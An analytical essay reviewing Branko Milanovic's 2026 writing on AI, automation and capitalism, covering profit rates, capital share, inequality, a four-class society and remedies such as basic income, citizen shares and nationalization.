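In the spring of 2026, Milanovic gave a new answer in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, one that depends less on what machines cannot do. He imagines an economy with two sectors. One is almost fully automated. The other employs a great many people and grows because automation in the first raises demand for care, nursing, sports, coaching, fine cooking, bartending and creative writing. Machines do some of these things only roughly, and people value others more because a person does them. He thinks humans are unlikely to appreciate an AI-generated ice skater as much as a real one, even if the two are equally beautiful.

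He expects this to divide the workforce. Some workers will lose skills, which he calls "dumbing-down", while others will become more skilled than workers are today because they have to stay ahead of the machines. AI may replace thousands of teachers, for example, but demand for really good ones will increase.

The ice skater is a better example than most of the others because audiences may still care who is skating, however good the machines become. A job that machines do badly is safe only until they do it well. Milanovic's own list includes creative writing, but a few paragraphs later he counts writing among the skills that machines may make redundant. His example of the teachers is also less comforting than he suggests, since thousands of them lose their jobs and he does not say how many really good ones there will be.

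### Profits without workers

Most of the essay is about whether capitalism could survive without this second sector. Milanovic begins with Marx and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked what Marxists should expect from AI. But Liu had asked that question a year earlier.

In Marx's theory, only living labor creates new value. A capitalist spends c on machines and materials and v on wages. The workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and the difference is surplus value, s. The rate of profit is s/(c+v). Each firm gains by automating ahead of its rivals, but when all of them do it, v shrinks, s shrinks with it, and the rate of profit falls, reaching zero when there are no workers left. Earlier Marxists, such as Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman, expected this to bring capitalism down.

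Milanovic argues that the second sector prevents it. Suppose that each sector has 100 units of capital, and that workers produce surplus value equal to their wages:

| | Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | s/(c+v) | Profit after prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| Human sector | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80% | 40 |
| Whole economy | 120 | 80 | 80 | 40% | 80 |

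Nobody would invest at 0 percent when 80 percent was available elsewhere. Capital therefore moves toward the human sector, which lowers the prices of its services and raises the prices of machine-made goods until both sectors earn 40 percent. The automated sector makes a profit of 40 although it employs no one. If the human sector doubles, total surplus value is 160 on a capital of 300, and the rate of profit rises to 53 percent. If the human sector disappears, there is no surplus value and the rate is zero.

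He reaches the same conclusion from mainstream, or neoclassical, economics. In a fully automated economy no one earns wages, so it is unclear who would buy all the new goods. Demand would collapse, and profits with it. Only a rise in labor-intensive work, or massive redistribution to people who do not work, could prevent this.

A reader replied under the essay with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In a simple economy without government or foreign trade, all income is either wages or profits, and all spending is either consumption or investment. If workers spend exactly what they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, and profits equal investment plus the owners' consumption. If wages are zero and owners spend 60 on building data centers and 40 on themselves, profits are 100. Such an economy need not run out of buyers, because the owners would be the buyers, though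 the reader admits that the transition to it would be a severe shock.

This seems right, and it makes the neoclassical half of the essay much less reassuring. Both halves also share a problem. Even if profits did fall to zero without a large human sector, this would show that capitalism needs such a sector, which it might not get. Luxemburg and Grossman used much the same reasoning to predict capitalism's end, but Milanovic goes straight on to a "less dismal future for labor".

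The reader suspects that if AI impoverishes workers, the spending of the rich will have to sustain demand for services. Ricardo similarly wrote in 1821 that workers should want the rich to spend their money on menial servants rather than fine clothes or furniture, because servants add to the demand for labor. An economy with many servants would fit Milanovic's model, though these are presumably not the better jobs he had in mind.

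### Will people get tired of what machines make?

The argument therefore depends on the preference for human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference could be enough. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. But K can grow without limit while the number of people cannot, and each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer, and L stays at 1, people spend about 9 percent of their money on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10, by which point they have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want.

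Forethought doubts that this will happen, because the formula assumes a fixed set of machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on songs. That prediction would have been wrong, because others invented cars and smartphones, which no number of yurts could replace. If AI systems can invent new goods as well as make them, people may never have enough. Time also limits spending on human performers, because watching one takes an evening that the viewer could spend on something a machine has made more entertaining.

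This objection applies Milanovic's second fallacy to his own later essay. In 2019 he argued that technology keeps creating needs nobody had foreseen, and gave the smartphone as an example. His 2026 argument, however, depends on people turning from what machines make to what other people do. The better machines are at inventing new products, the less reason there is to expect that shift.

Forethought acknowledges that some human activities may resist automation, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play it. Milanovic's human sector also includes nursing and care, where the wish for a human being may be stronger than in entertainment. Another reader of his essay wondered whether children who grow up with AI-generated writing and music will share that wish, which nobody can know yet. Forethought's argument also concerns labor's share of total income. Wages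 might still rise in absolute terms while that share fell toward zero, but most of the gains would then go to the machines' owners.

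## Who gains, who loses and what to do about it

Milanovic conceded in 2019 that automation, like any labor-saving machinery, could raise the capital share and so increase inequality (p. 198). He does not say there how large the effect could become. An accounting identity shows what it depends on:

capital share = rate of return × capital/income ratio

Suppose a country's capital is worth five years of national income and earns 6 percent a year. Its owners then receive 6% × 5 = 30 percent of national income. Now suppose firms install enough machines to bring capital to seven years of income. Because capital is more plentiful, it probably earns less, say 5 percent. The owners' share still rises, to 5% × 7 = 35 percent. It would have stayed at 30 percent only if the return had fallen to about 4.3 percent.

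So a lot depends on how fast the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, which depends on how well machines can replace workers. A haulage company that buys a second truck for its only driver earns almost nothing on it. If trucks drive themselves, the second can earn as much as the first.

In September 2026 Milanovic applied similar reasoning to AI. He expects capital per worker to rise and the profit rate to hold steady or even increase. If the profit rate does fall, he assumes ("for sure, we believe") that it will not fall far enough to cancel the rise in capital.

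### How far AI could raise the capital share

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have a good argument that the rise could be enormous, which a blogger summarizes in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*. Once AI has general abilities and can act in the physical world, capital becomes a true substitute for labor. Extra machines can then do the work themselves, so they never run short of workers and the return on them need not fall. If the return stayed at 5 percent and capital were worth 15 years of national income, its owners would receive 75 percent of that income.

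Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, gets a smaller effect from much weaker assumptions. Data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people. The money spent on them would otherwise have built houses or factories, which need more workers, so the AI boom lowers the demand for labor. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably no mass unemployment. Milanovic could therefore be right about the number of jobs even if AI holds down wages.

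The case against a large rise in capital's share begins with work that machines cannot do. Suppose a medical treatment requires $50 of diagnosis by software and $50 of nursing. If better software cuts the cost of diagnosis to $1, the treatment costs $51, and capital's share of that cost falls from half to 2 percent. The rest pays for nursing. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how spending shifts in this way toward whatever is hardest to make more efficient. On this view, better AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

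This requires competition among the software companies. If only one of them can supply a good diagnosis, it can go on charging $50 and keep $49 as profit. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) similarly warns that a handful of companies that own the leading models could become toll roads across the economy. This risk depends on how many firms sell a robot and has little to do with whether the robot is an ordinary machine.

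The bottleneck argument seems sound as long as a good deal of important work needs people. After that, Trammell and Patel's argument takes over.

### Who owns the capital

The capital share measures how income is split between capital and labor, so a rise in it does not by itself make people more unequal. Suppose the richest tenth of the population receives 60 percent of all capital income and 30 percent of all wages. If the capital share rises from 30 to 35 percent, the top tenth's share of national income rises from 39 to 40.5 percent. If everybody owned the same amount of capital, the same rise would reduce the top tenth's share from 24 to 23 percent, because wages would be the only unequal part of income and would make up less of it.

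Real ownership is much closer to the first case. Milanovic gives American figures in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), an article he wrote with the historian Nils Gilman for the magazine Noema, and in its Italian translation, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Sixty percent of households have negligible income from capital. In 2022 the top 1 percent of capitalists received nearly $100,000 each from their investments, or about $400,000 for a family of four.

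The article is mainly about homoploutia, Milanovic's word for the same people having high incomes from both work and capital. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, meaning they are in the top tenth for labor income, capital income and total income. If labor and capital income were unrelated, roughly 1 percent would be in the top tenth for both. The actual share is below 1 percent in Mexico and 2 to 2.5 percent in Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The American share has risen steadily since the early 1980s, together with income inequality.

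Milanovic's interest in these people predates his interest in AI. Milanovic (2025) recalls that he called their rise "new capitalism" in *Capitalism, Alone* to contrast it with nineteenth-century capitalism, in which one class owned capital and another sold its labor.

A homoploutic household is very hard to ruin because its salary covers a bad year on the stock market and its investments cover the loss of a job. Milanović and Gilman expect AI to test this arrangement. A lawyer can live on dividends for a year between jobs, but a permanent fall in the demand for lawyers would be harder to withstand. By Milanović and Gilman's figures, a homoploutic family of four gets a little over $80,000 a year from capital. Without the salary, its income would be close to that of a typical American household, so it would drop out of the elite without becoming poor.

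There is also some evidence that AI narrows productivity gaps between workers. Leigh describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. In a randomized experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. Employers might keep these gains, however, and Leigh expects capital to gain most. If wages did follow productivity, and the richest tenth's share of wages fell from 30 to 25 percent, its share of national income would drop to about 37 percent, even with a capital share of 35 percent. The change in wages would therefore outweigh a modest rise in the capital share, but not a huge one. With a capital share of 50 percent, the top tenth would receive 42.5 percent of national income.

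### A society of four classes

In the summer of 2026 Milanovic combined many of these ideas in a long essay on his Substack, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. He begins by saying that nobody can predict what AI will do. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most parts of the economy can use it, like electricity. It might enter 90 percent of activities, or it might disappoint. He sees no point in asking labor economists whether it will cause unemployment. They can study the effects of one machine or a rise in the minimum wage, but nobody knows how widely firms will apply AI or how that will affect the demand for labor. He therefore offers questions, then a sketch of the world AI might produce.

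AI may increase total output or merely shift existing work from people to machines. Milanovic dictated most of the essay, but says dictation has not made him produce more essays. Either way, he thinks output per unit of human labor will almost certainly rise, since otherwise output would have to shrink as much as labor does.

He is more worried about the surplus population, in which he includes anyone who would need five years or more of retraining. If they came to 15 or 20 percent of the labor force, he thinks they would be a political problem that money could not solve. Unemployment benefits might have to run for years instead of six or nine months, and some people might never work. He expects such people to be unhappy even with an income, to have plenty of time to plot rebellions, and to be easy for political operators to exploit. Some of the new "techno-lords" might try to lead them against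 other techno-lords, as rich men did against each other in the late Roman republic.

Total profits would rise, but the rate of profit could go either way. An economy that earns profits of 50 on capital of 1,000 has a profit rate of 5 percent. If companies invest another 500 in AI and total profits rise to 65, the rate falls to 4.3 percent. But AI may also make old equipment worthless. If 400 of the older capital loses its value while total profits stay at 65, the rate rises to 5.9 percent. Milanovic notes that the owners of the "wrong" capital would be ruined and might join the malcontents. In his spring essay, which appeared in Serbian as *Veštačka inteligencija i kraj kapitalizma* (2026), he made the stronger claim that the rate must tend toward zero if AI takes over the whole economy.

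The write-off doesn't change the capital share, because profits are still 65. It raises the rate of return and lowers the capital/income ratio in the same proportion. So Milanovic can be unsure about the rate of profit and still conclude that the capital share would "almost certainly" rise. He therefore thinks inequality would probably rise too, but he isn't certain, since people in the middle of the wealth distribution might also gain capital income. He is certain only that the surplus population would push inequality up, because its benefits would be much lower than its former wages.

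The result is a society of four classes. The surplus population at the bottom lives on a minimum benefit for life and is kept docile with cheap streaming entertainment. A large class of service workers above it earns low to moderate wages doing jobs that AI cannot yet do, and its members are always in danger of falling into the bottom class. The homoploutic are the next class up, and the extraordinarily rich, who might number in the thousands, are at the top.

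Milanovic compares this to pre-industrial societies, which also lacked a sizable middle class. He limits the sketch to rich countries and suggests that poorer ones might keep a more familiar structure and be more stable. That would overturn the twentieth-century belief that development brings a middle class and political calm. He may be right, but Leigh points out that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, which have grown by exporting services. They could lose office jobs without owning any of the companies that automated them.

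The sketch seems weakest on the third class, the homoploutic. Milanovic writes that they might become more numerous because their high incomes let them buy shares in the most profitable sectors. But they can keep buying only while their high salaries last, and programmers and lawyers are as exposed to AI as anyone. He takes this threat more seriously in Noema.

### What changed after 2019

Milanovic sounds much more worried in the 2026 essay than in section 5.3 of the book. He treats the impossibility of knowing what future technology will bring as a source of needless fear in the book, but as a reason to sketch the dangers in the essay. The later view is easier to defend, because it makes sense to prepare for a serious possibility without knowing that it will happen.

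He also changed his view of how much displaced workers matter to everyone else. In 2019 he held that their losses did not affect society as a whole, but by 2026 he thought they could destabilize it. He may think that only the numbers differ, because a society can absorb a few thousand ruined weavers more easily than a fifth of its labor force. But the book did not limit its claim to small numbers of workers, and the argument about AI is mostly about how many will be displaced.

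His view of the machines themselves has changed less. He still writes that "AI is like any other capital", much as he wrote that robots are like any other machine. But he now distinguishes between a specific technology, whose effects economists can study, and a general-purpose one, whose effects they cannot. This distinction does not quite explain his change in tone, because electricity was also a general-purpose technology, and it belongs to the two hundred years of experience that he found so reassuring in 2019.

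Milanovic does not mention the 2019 passage in the summer essay, and it would be wrong to call the essay a retraction. In September, he described it as being about a "dystopian society some people fear", which makes it a scenario rather than a forecast. That description slightly understates the essay's claims, because although he leaves the size of the surplus population open, he asserts the rise in the capital share as his own view.

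### Basic income, shares or nationalization

Milanovic remains doubtful about universal basic income. In section 5.3b (pp. 201–205), he raises four objections to it and says that none is decisive alone.

Milanovic points out that countries have very little experience with universal basic income. His two national examples are Mongolia, which for a few years paid its citizens out of mining revenue, and Iran, which introduced cash payments when it cut energy subsidies. Neither had to tax workers heavily to fund the payments, so a rich country can learn little from them about what would happen if it did.

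He also objects to the cost. A UBI equal to a quarter of average income costs a quarter of national income, minus what the government saves on the benefits it replaces. Richer people would pay much of theirs back in tax, so the net transfer is smaller, but the government still has to collect the money.

Another objection is that UBI would break with social insurance. Existing welfare states mostly insure people against particular misfortunes, such as illness or losing a job, while a basic income pays everyone the same regardless of circumstances. By Milanovic's own account, this objection had lost some of its force by 2026. Unemployment insurance works when most people are employed most of the time. With a surplus population of 20 percent, he writes, the welfare system would have to change whether governments chose long-term benefits or a guaranteed income.

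Finally, he is uneasy about a society in which many people do not work. The reason they are not working matters a lot. A government can refuse to pay a basic income that would tempt people to leave their jobs, but if machines have taken the jobs, refusing leaves people idle and poor. In 2026 he is still uneasy, but now about idleness caused by AI.

A guaranteed minimum income for the surplus population is nevertheless one of three remedies in his September essay. Milanovic thinks it may solve the economic problem but leave psychological or sociological ones. The second is to give each citizen shares in the top AI companies and ban their resale. Otherwise, people short of money would sell their shares to richer people, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. The third is to nationalize the AI companies and pay the profits into a fund for all citizens.

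Shares and nationalization follow directly from the identity, because inequality need not rise with capital income if everyone owns some of the capital. But the payments might be small. If AI raised the capital share from 30 to 35 percent and citizens received the entire increase, each would get only 5 percent of average income, too little to replace a wage. If the share rose to 75 percent, each would get 45 percent of average income and could probably live on it. These remedies therefore work best in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where wages have nearly disappeared. In a milder case, displaced workers would still need something like the guaranteed income that Milanovic has doubts about.

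He thinks the two options would distribute income similarly but differ in who has control. He argues for nationalizing mainly on safety grounds, because AI companies compete so hard, for so much money, that none of them has time to consider whether the technology could be catastrophic. This is a respectable argument, but a single government could nationalize only its own companies, and the race between countries would continue. Nationalizing would also give that government a great deal of power, which should concern Milanovic, since he has written a book about state-led capitalism in China. Neither plan helps citizens of countries without a leading AI company, which is a surprising gap for an economist known for studying global inequality.

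None of the three remedies provides jobs. A comment under the summer essay proposes public spending on labor-intensive services such as education, health care and the arts, which would at least address the idleness that worries Milanovic. It would cost a lot, and a laid-off programmer might need years of training before being much help in a hospital.
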